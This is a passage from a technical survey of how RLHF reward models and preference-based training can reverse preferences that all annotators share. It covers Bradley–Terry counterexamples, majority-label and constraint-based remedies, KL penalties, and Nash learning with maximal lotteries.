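Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or between responses whose features are far apart, have more influence on how training uses the budget, because ranking them wrongly can add more to the loss. In the six-response example, c′ scores level with c only if w₂ is twice w₁, and the best such weights are about (0.22, 0.43). As ε shrinks, switching from (0.47, 0) to these weights adds about 0.05 to the total loss on the other comparisons but reduces the loss on c′ against c by only about 0.23ε.

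One version of the example isolates the effect of a limited budget by removing the disagreement and imposing the limit directly. A single annotator has weights (0.5, 1) and compares three responses: x at (1, 0), y at (0, 0) and z at (−0.1, 0.1). Her utilities are 0.5 for x, 0.05 for z and 0 for y, so she ranks them x, z, y. If the weights could be any size, training could scale hers up indefinitely, keeping every pair in the right order and bringing the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

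If the weights must have length 1 (w₁² + w₂² = 1), her own weights scale to about (0.45, 0.89) and give a total loss of 1.68. The weights with the lowest loss, 1.34, are about (1.00, 0.06), but they score z about 0.09 below y, even though she prefers z. This happens because x differs from y and z almost entirely in the first feature, where x is far ahead. Moving weight to that feature therefore lowers the loss on the two comparisons involving x by more than it raises the loss on the comparison between y and z.

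Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Bradley–Terry training can also violate weak Pareto when comparisons point in every direction equally often but responses are further apart in some directions than in others.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes a related effect in reward models whose language model is trained along with the final layer. The size of an update depends on the prediction error and on how far apart the two responses' features are. When the features are close, raising one score and lowering the other require nearly opposite changes to the same parameters, so the changes almost cancel. In the six-response example with ε = 0.1, a and c are 20 times as far apart as c′ and c, so at the same prediction error, comparing a with c moves the weights 20 times as far as comparing c′ with c.

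### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that replacing a linear reward with a polynomial of any fixed degree does not rule out violations of weak Pareto. Their theorem covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Violations can occur with only two features and three annotators, even when none of the annotators' weights are negative.

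The simplest case of their construction has a linear reward. Suppose the two features are helpfulness and harmlessness, two annotators care only about the first, and the third cares only about the second. They compare four responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score as δ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₀ | δ | δ | −2δ |
| c₂ | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| c₃ | 1.88 | −2.76 | 0.88 |

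For a small positive δ, c₀ is better than c₁ on both features, so all three annotators prefer it. Yet the fitted weights approach (−1, −1), which gives c₀ a lower reward than c₁. The majority favours helpfulness, but every large gain in helpfulness comes with an even larger loss of harmlessness. A reward that falls as either feature rises can therefore give the more helpful responses higher scores. This reward fits the disputed comparisons as well as any set of scores could, and c₀ and c₁ differ too little for their comparison to change the weights much.

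A curved reward could fit these four responses without the reversal, so higher degrees require more responses. For polynomials of degree d, Hollender and Kraiczy use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They arrange the responses so that, when c₀ and c₁ coincide, the same downward-sloping reward is the unique best fit among polynomials of degree at most d. Separating c₀ and c₁ slightly then changes the best fit only a little, so the order stays wrong.

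They also proved a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero until a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, and then rises in a straight line. For every width of two or more units, training can violate weak Pareto under some finite limit on the size of the parameters, with the same conditions on the loss. The network's output is made up of flat pieces, and its width limits their number. With enough responses on each piece, the disputed comparisons determine the slope near the unanimous pair. The construction uses 27 responses for a network of width 2 and 1,683 for one of width 10.

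In both theorems, the size of the reward model is fixed before the data is chosen. For any fixed set of responses with distinct features, a large enough network could give every response the score it needed, which would restore the Borda guarantee for those responses. The theorems don't show that larger reward models do worse, only that no size they cover is safe for all data. Even if a model fit the training responses perfectly, the shared parameters would still determine the scores of new responses.

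Most reward models used in practice are transformers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the failure extends to transformers of fixed architecture and to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of fixed features, under the same assumptions about the loss and suitable limits on the parameters.

### Coarse and detailed features

The features themselves can also be the problem, because two responses with identical features must get the same score even if people can easily tell them apart. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study rewards that can be any function of the features, and ask how the fit changes as the features become more detailed.

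In their example, y₁ beats y₂ in two thirds of comparisons, y₂ beats y₃ in two thirds, and y₃ beats y₁ in two thirds. The responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, it must give y₁ and y₃ the same score, although people prefer y₃ to y₁ twice as often as the reverse. With both features, the model can score all three separately, but no set of scores reproduces the win rates. To match each win rate, the winner's score must exceed the loser's by log 2. The three differences around the cycle would then sum to 3 log 2, but they must sum to zero for any three scores.

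Dong and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. Let p be the actual win rate for a pair. Let p̃ be the average win rate over all pairs with the same features as that pair, and let q be the rate that the reward model predicts. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows every p. It splits into two parts:

excess loss = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q),

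where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how badly q predicts p, and is zero only if they are equal. They call the first part the embedding loss, which comes from features that lump different responses together. The second part is the agreement cost, which arises when no scores match the averaged win rates, or when training misses the scores that would.

In the three-response example, the first feature alone gives p̃ = 1/2 for every pair. The embedding loss is then D(2/3, 1/2) ≈ 0.057 for each comparison between different responses, and the agreement cost can be zero. Adding the second feature reduces the embedding loss to zero. But each response wins half its comparisons, so the best available scores are all equal and the agreement cost rises to 0.057, leaving the total unchanged.

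Dong and colleagues also proved a lower bound for rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the averaged win rates. The excess loss is at least

2e + (1/2) × log²((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) × C.

The term e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. C is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ. Cycles that contain very lopsided pairs get less weight. As features become more detailed, e can only fall and a lower bound on C can only rise.

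The experiments used simulated preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. Features for the real data came from pretrained sentence encoders. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

If the detailed features include the coarse ones, a reward that doesn't use the extra detail can still give exactly the same scores as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't go up. Any rise in the total loss must then come from how the researchers fitted or estimated the scores, and better training might remove it.

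More detailed features mostly help to satisfy the Pareto principles. Two responses with the same features must get the same score, which violates weak Pareto if everyone prefers one of them. Coarse features can also reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone ranks four responses a, b, c, d, and the features are the same for a, c and d but different for b. Then b wins two of its three comparisons with that group, so it scores above all of them, even though everyone prefers a to b. Majority cycles don't create this risk if each annotator's preferences are transitive, because the Borda order then respects unanimous preferences however many cycles the data contain.

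Dong and colleagues also doubt that training the features and the reward together will lead to the right level of detail. In their model, each round fits a reward and then makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round's data. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only where all the responses in the data have the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose. Unlike standard RLHF, their update has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty can stop the process before the scores become equal, so this result is weak evidence about the usual pipeline.

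### From constructed examples to real reward models

The theorems of Ge and colleagues and of Hollender and Kraiczy show that violations are possible for data chosen to produce them. These results rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often violations occur. Halpern and colleagues argue that violations matter even if perfect unanimity is rare, because each one ignores the strongest consensus annotators can express.

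The examples are less artificial than the near-copies may make them look. In the six-response example with ε = 0.1, the fitted weights are about (0.42, 0.09), and c′ scores about 0.04 below c. The reversal persists until ε reaches about 0.45, when a and its copy are almost half as far apart as a and b. The general proof uses tiny distances to shrink the unanimous comparison's influence to almost nothing, but this example doesn't need them.

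Halpern and colleagues observe that near-copies are also common in real data. Misranking two paraphrases usually does little harm, but two answers can be almost identical as text and differ in something important, such as whether a dose is 5 or 50 milligrams. If their features are also close, a unanimous preference for the correct dose has little influence on the fit.

Disagreement could in principle reverse a unanimous preference even with many more features than the two in the examples. A language model typically produces hundreds or thousands, which is enough to rank a handful of responses to one prompt in any order. But the reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, and the total number of responses can be far larger than the number of features. The loss depends only on the differences between the features of the responses compared, so the disputed comparisons can come from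 other prompts. For example, disagreement about how long an answer to a political question should be could reverse a unanimous preference between two answers about washing a wool jumper.

The examples also assume that annotators never make mistakes, and this assumption can change the ranking. Suppose the two groups in the six-response example choose with Bradley–Terry noise, with the utilities in the table as their latent utilities. As ε approaches zero, the fitted weights approach (0.16, 0.72) instead of (0.47, 0), and c′ correctly ranks above c. This happens because the noise makes win rates reflect how strongly people feel, and the larger group feels strongly about the second feature. If all the utilities were ten times as large, the comparisons that determine the weights would have almost no label noise, and the reversal would return. Such reversals are therefore a greater risk when annotators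 disagree firmly and consistently than when most of the disagreement is noise.

Other simplifications favour the reward model. Ge and colleagues give it every annotator's complete ranking, which makes their negative result stronger. Gaps in real data can also cause reversals. Experiments are needed to show how often reversals happen. In one real data set, Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed about 2 per cent of unanimous preferences.

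## Training methods that protect unanimous preferences

### How often ordinary training reverses a unanimous preference

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. For each trial, the researchers drew 500 of the 2,710 groups at random, converted each of their 2,000 statements into 768 features with a pretrained text encoder, and fitted a single set of weights to the within-group comparisons from all 500 groups.

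On average, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.24 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.71 per cent of other majority preferences. The researchers' method, which adds a small correction to each statement's score during training, reversed 0.44 and 1.72 per cent respectively. Bradley–Terry's overall reversal rate of 17.51 per cent implies that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, or roughly 750 per trial. Bradley–Terry therefore reversed about 17 unanimous preferences per trial, and the new method about three.

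These rates come from the comparisons that the researchers used for training, so they don't show how well either reward ranks new statements. The baseline may also look worse than it should, because Nasipuri and colleagues kept every Bradley–Terry weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fit after at most 100 steps. Some of the reversals could come from those limits rather than from the loss.

The new method also lost its advantage on unanimous preferences in most of the tests with fewer features. The table shows the percentage of preferences reversed in some of these tests, and its last row gives the result with the full 768 features.

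| Groups | Features | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: new method | Other majority: Bradley–Terry | Other majority: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.93 | 13.69 | 36.53 | 32.52 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.70 | 5.91 | 29.03 | 17.26 |
| 500 | 150 | 8.34 | 9.26 | 31.40 | 28.17 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.34 | 5.07 | 26.35 | 16.12 |
| 500 | 768 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 22.71 | 1.72 |

Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new method in five of the eight tests with compressed features, though it always reversed more of the other majority preferences. This is probably because Bradley–Terry training gives more weight to larger majorities, while the new method weights all majorities equally. When two scores are equal, a preference shared by all five people has five times as much influence on a Bradley–Terry fit as a three-to-two split.

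Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-response counterexample with randomly drawn labels. The simulation gave 60 per cent of annotators one set of weights and 40 per cent another, and drew between 5 and 2,000 labels for each pair of responses. Over 30 runs at each sample size, Bradley–Terry training reversed the unanimous preference more often as the number of labels grew. It did so in every run at 2,000 labels per pair, because the error comes from the loss and more data can't correct it.

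Rawat made the annotators almost perfectly consistent except when they compared near-copies. The reversal depends on annotators disagreeing this firmly, so the simulation confirms the theorem but doesn't estimate how often reversals happen in practice.

### Training on majority labels

A simple remedy is to train only on the majority's choice for each pair, which produces the Copeland order when every response has its own score. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this by weighting the Bradley–Terry loss so that a label counts only if it agrees with the majority. In the three-colour example, the order becomes blue, red, green, which agrees with every majority and keeps red above green, as all five people want.

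The Copeland order always satisfies weak Pareto, but whether it satisfies strong Pareto depends on how the developer treats indifference. Suppose one annotator in ten prefers a to b and the other nine are indifferent. If a response needs the votes of more than half of all annotators to defeat another, neither defeats the other and the two can tie. If it only needs more votes than the other response, a defeats b. Since a also does at least as well as b against every other response, a scores higher and strong Pareto holds.

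Majority labels require several annotators per pair. With only one annotator, the majority label is that person's label, so the new loss is the same as the old one.

Linear rewards are a harder case, but Ge and colleagues proved that training on majority labels produces the majority's ranking whenever some linear reward can produce it. Scaling up that reward's weights brings the loss on every pair as close as desired to its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong and so has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 on that pair under the Bradley–Terry loss. Weak Pareto then holds, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference.

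If no linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, training has to reverse some majority preference, and majority labels don't record which preferences are unanimous. This is why every linear rule that uses only majority results can violate weak Pareto. In Ge and colleagues' nine-response example, where every linear reward puts some response above the ninth, each of the five annotators ranks one of four responses, c₁ to c₄, first and the ninth response second. Two possible groups of annotators produce the same majority result on every pair:

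| Group | First choices of the five annotators | Response that everyone ranks below the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| A | c₂, c₃, c₃, c₄, c₄ | c₁ |
| B | c₁, c₁, c₃, c₃, c₄ | c₂ |

A rule that uses only majority results must give both groups the same ranking. Putting c₁ above the ninth response reverses a unanimous preference in group A, and putting c₂ above it reverses one in group B. Putting any of the other six responses above the ninth causes the same problem.

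### Writing the constraints into the rule

Ge and colleagues' own solution, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, treats unanimous preferences as constraints. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count how many rivals each response defeats by majority.
2. Take the response with the highest count that has no position yet. Check whether any weights would put it next while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference.
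3. If such weights exist, place the response there. If not, try the response with the next-highest count.
4. Repeat until every position is full.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently. The constraints require r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 whenever a must rank above b. Any positive number would work in place of 1, because multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies every gap between scores by the same constant.

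For group A, the ninth response beats all eight rivals, but no weights put it first. c₁ and c₂ have the next most wins, with six each. Every annotator prefers the ninth response to c₁, so the rule can't put c₁ first and puts c₂ first instead. Weights that do this exist because one annotator's own ranking starts with c₂. The ninth response then comes second.

The constraints need to be explicit, because even a rule that uses full vote counts can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues tested a rule that picks the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements, summed over annotators and pairs. In their example, six annotators rank 20 responses in seven small sets, and the features force every linear ranking to reverse at least one set. One set is a single pair on which everyone agrees, so reversing it adds six disagreements. Each of the other sets contains three pairs, and five annotators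 favour one order while one favours the reverse. Reversing one of these sets adds 15 disagreements and removes three, a net increase of 12, so the rule reverses the unanimous pair instead.

Leximax Copeland assumes that every annotator ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features and is never indifferent. This assumption guarantees that the rule finds a ranking. Without it, the rule may return nothing. For example, it would return nothing if length were the only feature and everyone liked the medium-length answer best. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a developer can't test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

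Ge and colleagues note that the rule uses only the majority results and the list of unanimous preferences, which a developer could estimate from a sample. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because ranking m responses can require solving up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, or about two million for the 2,000 statements in the Habermas data.

In Rawat's simulation, leximax Copeland never reversed the unanimous preference, and with 100 or more labels per pair it reproduced the majority's entire ranking in every run. The first result follows from the constraint, which the simulation enforced even when labels were few and noisy. A real developer would have to infer from such labels that the preference was unanimous. The rule made no difference at the top of the ranking, where it usually put the response that the smaller group liked least, as Bradley–Terry training did.

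Under the rule's assumptions, no annotator is ever indifferent, so weak and strong Pareto coincide and the rule satisfies both. If annotators could be indifferent, the developer could add a constraint for every pair that strong Pareto covers. Some weights would still meet all the constraints, because the sum of everyone's weights ranks a above b whenever nobody prefers b and somebody prefers a.

### Adding a correction to each response

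Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumption about how annotators rank responses. They give each response c its own correction e(c), so that

r(c) = weighted sum of c's features + e(c).

A single linear program then chooses the weights and corrections. It minimises the total size of the corrections, the sum of |e(c)| over all responses, under two conditions:

- If a must rank above b, then r(a) ≥ r(b) + η, where η is a small positive margin.
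- Every weight lies between −1 and 1. Without this limit, huge weights could meet the margins with tiny corrections, and the total would reveal little about how well the features fit the preferences.

The required preferences are all the majority preferences, including the unanimous ones. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no scores can satisfy them all, so the researchers order the responses by how many rivals defeat them, fewest first, and drop the majority preferences that contradict this order. They never drop a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a defeats b, and any response that defeats a also defeats b. So a has fewer defeats than b and comes before it in the order.

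Suppose everyone ranks three answers medium, long, short, and length is the only feature. With η = 0.01, the program gives length a weight of 0.005 and corrects only the medium answer:

| Answer | Length | Score from the weight | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Long | 2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total correction needed for m responses is at most η times m²/4, with m²/4 rounded down. Setting every weight to zero and spacing the scores η apart, centred on zero, in an order that meets the requirements gives this total. For example, four responses would get 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, for a total of 4η. Good features can reduce the total, but features that barely distinguish the responses help less. If no allowed weights can separate any two responses by more than η/2, the corrections must supply at least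 half of every required margin. When every pair has a required order, the total is then at least half the bound.

In the Habermas data, η was 0.00001. Separating the four statements in each of the 500 groups with corrections alone would take corrections totaling 500 × 4η = 0.02. The program's corrections totaled about 0.002, so the features supplied most of the separation. The total means little without this comparison, because a developer can always shrink it by choosing a smaller η.

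The guarantee covers only the corrected scores, and each correction belongs to one response in the training data. A new response from the language model has no correction, so only the weights determine its score. In the length example, the weight alone ranks the long answer above the medium one, although everyone prefers the medium one.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the program, equal to λ times the total amount by which the weights alone fall short of the margin η on the required preferences. Suppose a single annotator ranks four responses from best to worst, and their only feature has the values −1, −2, 60 and −3 in that order. With η = 1 and no penalty, the smallest total correction is 3.03, with a weight of −0.016. Without the corrections, that weight reverses four of her six preferences. With λ = 30, the total correction rises to 4.95, but the weight becomes 0.016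 and reverses only two. No weight can do better, because a single feature allows only two strict rankings.

However large λ is, the total correction never exceeds (η + Δ√d) times m²/4, again rounded down, where d is the number of features and Δ is the greatest distance between the features of two responses with a required order.

Even with the penalty, the program can choose weights that reverse a unanimous preference when other weights would preserve it. The program treats unanimous preferences and narrow majorities alike, so its weights depend only on which option the majority prefers in each comparison, and Ge and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies. A developer could reduce the risk by penalising reversals of unanimous preferences more heavily.

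The weights alone guarantee neither weak nor strong Pareto, but the corrected scores satisfy weak Pareto. They could also satisfy strong Pareto if the developer added the pairs that strong Pareto covers to the required preferences.

### Choosing which comparisons to train on

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and examine the data. If annotators have linear preferences, a comparison affects training only through the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of this difference determines which response each annotator prefers, and its length scales the gap between the responses' scores under any given weights.

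They proved that linear training satisfies weak Pareto if these differences point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. At least two annotators must have weights that point in different directions. Otherwise, the learned weights could grow without limit, and no best fit would exist. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. It also applies to responses outside the training data, so if every annotator would prefer one new response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.

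The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, an annotator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to her own weights. For a given length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose the fitted weights gave a negative score to a change in the features that every annotator considered good. Turning the weights far enough towards that change, without altering their length, would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Everyone's loss would fall, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

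For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation gives a stronger result. If the response that an annotator prefers leads by t, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−t)) = log(e^(t/2) + e^(−t/2)) − t/2.

The first term is the same for t and −t, so with even data its average is the same for every annotator and depends only on the length of the fitted weights. The second term lowers the loss as the fitted weights line up with the annotator's own. When this term is added up over annotators, the best direction is the sum of everyone's weights, each scaled to length 1. If nobody prefers b to a and somebody prefers a, this sum ranks a higher. If everyone is indifferent, it gives a and b equal scores. With even data, Bradley–Terry training therefore also satisfies strong Pareto and Pareto indifference. For the other losses, the theorem establishes only weak Pareto.

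For the two groups in the six-response example, the fitted weights would point along (−0.12, 0.63). They rank c′ above c, as everyone prefers. They also rank b above a, although two thirds of annotators prefer a, because a and b differ only in the first feature and the larger group cares mostly about the second. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that training on even data doesn't generally protect majority preferences, but they doubt that it should. With two groups of annotators, following the majority would mean switching abruptly from one group's weights to the other's when the second group's share passed one half.

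The lengths matter because they can change the relative sizes of the fitted weights. Suppose two groups of almost equal size have nearly opposite weights, and the slightly larger group values both features equally. The groups agree only about a narrow range of changes, which increase the second feature and reduce the first by about as much. With equal lengths, the fitted weights are barely consistent with that agreement. If responses differ slightly more along the second feature, a smaller second weight produces the same gap in scores. The first feature then counts for relatively more in the fitted reward, which reverses the unanimous preferences.

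A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. This leaves linear annotators' preferences unchanged and, in the six-response example, removes the reversal. As ε approaches zero, the fitted weights become about (0.27, 1.13) instead of (0.47, 0), and c′ outranks c. The comparison between these near-copies now has as much influence as any other. But annotators' mistakes about nearly identical responses also gain influence.

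Making the directions uniform is much harder. With 768 features, covering every direction to within 60 degrees would take more than 10⁴⁰ comparisons. A random sample might be balanced enough without covering every direction, but Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how large it would have to be. They suggest checking which directions dominate the data, giving more weight to rare ones and collecting new comparisons where necessary. Reweighting can't supply missing directions, and a developer who needs a particular difference in features has to find two texts that produce it.

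In one respect, the condition is less demanding than it looks. If a feature is stretched, a linear reward can still produce the same scores by giving that feature a smaller weight. The theorem also allows the differences to vary randomly in length, as long as their lengths don't depend on the direction or the annotator. Bradley–Terry training therefore still satisfies weak Pareto if the differences follow a multidimensional bell curve centred on zero, even one that is much wider in some directions than in others. Dividing each of these differences by its length without first undoing the stretch could make weak Pareto fail. Undoing the stretch afterwards would still make the directions uniform, but the lengths would then depend on the direction.

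Hollender and Kraiczy's results are purely theoretical. Nobody has yet shown that rebalancing comparisons would lower the 2 per cent reversal rate in the Habermas data, where people's preferences may not be linear in the features.

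## From the reward to the model's answers

Even if a reward ranks every pair of responses correctly, the trained model may still favour the worse one, because training usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A response that everyone rejects can therefore remain the most likely answer if the model often gave it before this training.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

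Most RLHF algorithms use such a penalty, according to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). The penalty makes training more stable and limits how far the model's answers drift from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

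(sum over responses y of π(y) × r(y)) − λ × KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the sum over responses y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any policy π, the objective equals λ log Z − λ × KL(π, π*), which is highest when π and π* are the same.

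Suppose the model has two possible answers, a and b, and everyone prefers a. The starting model gives b 80 per cent of the time and a 20 per cent of the time. The reward of a is higher by 1, as it would be if each annotator picked a about 73 times in 100. With λ = 1,

π*(b) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × e) ≈ 0.60.

The reward satisfies weak Pareto, but the trained model still gives the rejected answer about 60 per cent of the time. The two answers become equally likely only when λ falls to about 0.72. At λ = 0.1, the rejected answer has a probability of 0.02 per cent.

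### Pareto principles for policies

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a Pareto principle for policies, which requires that if everyone ranks *a* above *b*, the policy gives *a* at least as much probability as *b*. The policy in the example violates this principle because it gives 40 per cent probability to *a* and 60 per cent to *b*.

A weaker condition survives. Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b gives

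π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/λ).

So whenever the reward ranks a above b, training raises the odds of a against b, however strong the penalty is. Halpern and colleagues express this by comparing each response's final probability with its starting one. In the example, a's probability doubles and b's falls by a quarter.

Social choice theorists often use a stricter condition, ex post efficiency. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) defines it as giving zero probability to any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) allows for ties and extends the requirement to any option for which some alternative is at least as good for everyone and strictly better for someone. This version is the counterpart of strong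 Pareto. Penalised training can't satisfy either version if the starting model ever gives the rejected response, because an exponential is never zero. It can satisfy Kim and colleagues' condition, and always does if the reward respects unanimity and the starting model gives every response the same probability.

For single texts, their condition may be too demanding. A 200-word answer might start with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰, against one in 100 for a bare "Yes". Even if everyone prefers the longer answer, its reward would have to be about 110λ higher to make it more likely. Nobody would want that, since the model could give thousands of other good long answers instead. The condition makes more sense for groups of answers with the same content. Suppose answers that state the correct dose of a drug have a reward of 1, answers that state a wrong dose have a reward of 0, and the wrong answers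 start with a total probability of 80 per cent. With λ = 1, the model still states a wrong dose 60 per cent of the time.

Weakening the penalty helps if the reward is right but does harm if it is wrong. In the six-response example with ε = 0.1, c′ scores about 0.04 below c, although everyone prefers c′. If the two start out equally likely, the model gives c only 1.04 times as often as c′ with λ = 1, but about 55 times as often with λ = 0.01. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to the penalty itself because it leaves the model somewhere between the target that people's comparisons imply and an unaligned pretrained model.

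Without a penalty, training puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward. If every response has its own score and the data are complete, this response also has the highest Borda score. Kim and colleagues list the rule of choosing that response as satisfying their Pareto principle. The rule is also ex post efficient, because a response that everyone ranks below another has a lower Borda score and can't come first.

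### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some researchers do without scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent majority cycles. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any other policy:

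maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. This describes a game between two players with the same options, so the best policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without a penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery. Let the margin M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery, or probability distribution over responses, is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who studied them in more detail in 1984.

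If one response beats every rival by majority, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the three-colour example, that response is blue, although Bradley–Terry training puts red first. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes responses. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two people rank three options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. The maximal lottery assigns 60 per cent to a and 20 per cent each to b and c. Against an opponent who always answers b, for instance, a wins often but narrowly and c loses less often but more heavily, so the wins and losses exactly offset each other.

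A maximal lottery never gives any probability to a response that everyone ranks below another. For the proof, suppose everyone prefers a to b, but a lottery p gives b some probability s > 0. Let q be the same lottery with b's probability moved to a. Since p has an average margin of zero against itself, the average margin of q over p is

s × (sum over responses y of p(y) × (M(a, y) − M(b, y))).

No term in the sum is negative, because anyone who prefers b to y also prefers a to y. The term for y = b is s × (1 − 0) = s. So q beats p by at least s², and p is not maximal.

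If people are indifferent or choose noisily, M(a, b) can be less than 1. It is still positive if somebody has a higher latent utility for a than for b and nobody has a higher one for b, so the proof also covers the counterpart of strong Pareto. Brandt and colleagues report a stronger property. Say that a voter favours one lottery over another if, when one outcome is drawn from each, the first lottery is more likely to give the outcome she prefers. Then if any voter favours another lottery over a maximal one, some other voter favours the maximal one.

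The guarantee disappears when developers add the usual penalty. Munos and colleagues charge each player λ times the divergence of its policy from the starting model, and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as what game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium. Because the policy is the best reply to itself, it has the same form as before, with each response's chance of beating the model's own answers in place of its reward:

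π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(P(y beats π*)/λ) / Z.

Return to the two answers that start at 20 and 80 per cent, and suppose that people always choose a. If the model answers b, then a wins and b ties with itself. If the model answers a, then a ties and b loses. Either way, a's chance of winning is higher by exactly one half. With λ = 1, the rejected answer keeps

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^0.5) ≈ 0.71,

or about 71 per cent. Nash learning isn't necessarily worse than standard RLHF in this respect, because a penalty of the same strength matters more when the gap can never exceed 1. As before, the odds move towards the answer that everyone prefers, but the policy-level Pareto principle fails.

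Finding the equilibrium is also harder than maximising a fixed reward. The method of Munos and colleagues repeatedly improves the model against an opponent that blends its current policy with the starting one. In a summarisation test judged by a large language model, the best version won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with a standard RLHF model, while a version trained only against the starting model won 14.8 per cent. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't quite fair, because the two approaches use different learned models. The proof above assumes that the win rates are correct. A preference model with shared parameters could predict that most people prefer b when everyone prefers a, and Nash learning would then favour b.

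Kim and colleagues criticise unpenalised RLHF and Nash learning for ignoring minorities, since both always give a even if only 51 per cent of people prefer it to b. Their own baseline rule gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any rival, so here a gets 51 per cent and b gets 49. A response gets zero probability if some rival beats it in every comparison, so the rule respects unanimity when people always pick the response they prefer. But if everyone prefers a and picks it only 73 times in 100, the rule gives b 27 per cent, whereas a maximal lottery would give it zero.

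### Why comparisons don't reveal total utility

When people disagree, many developers would like to know which response gives people more in total. As in the Pell Grant example, win rates can point the other way, and a simpler case shows why no rule based on them can always be right. Suppose that replacing b with a changes the latent utilities of three people by +3, −1 and −1. The total rises by 1. If they choose with Bradley–Terry noise, a's win rate is

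(σ(3) + σ(−1) + σ(−1)) / 3 ≈ (0.953 + 0.269 + 0.269) / 3 ≈ 0.497,

so b wins slightly more often. The logistic curve flattens out, so the gain of 3 moves the win rate only about twice as far from one half as a loss of 1 does, and the two losses together outweigh it. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line.

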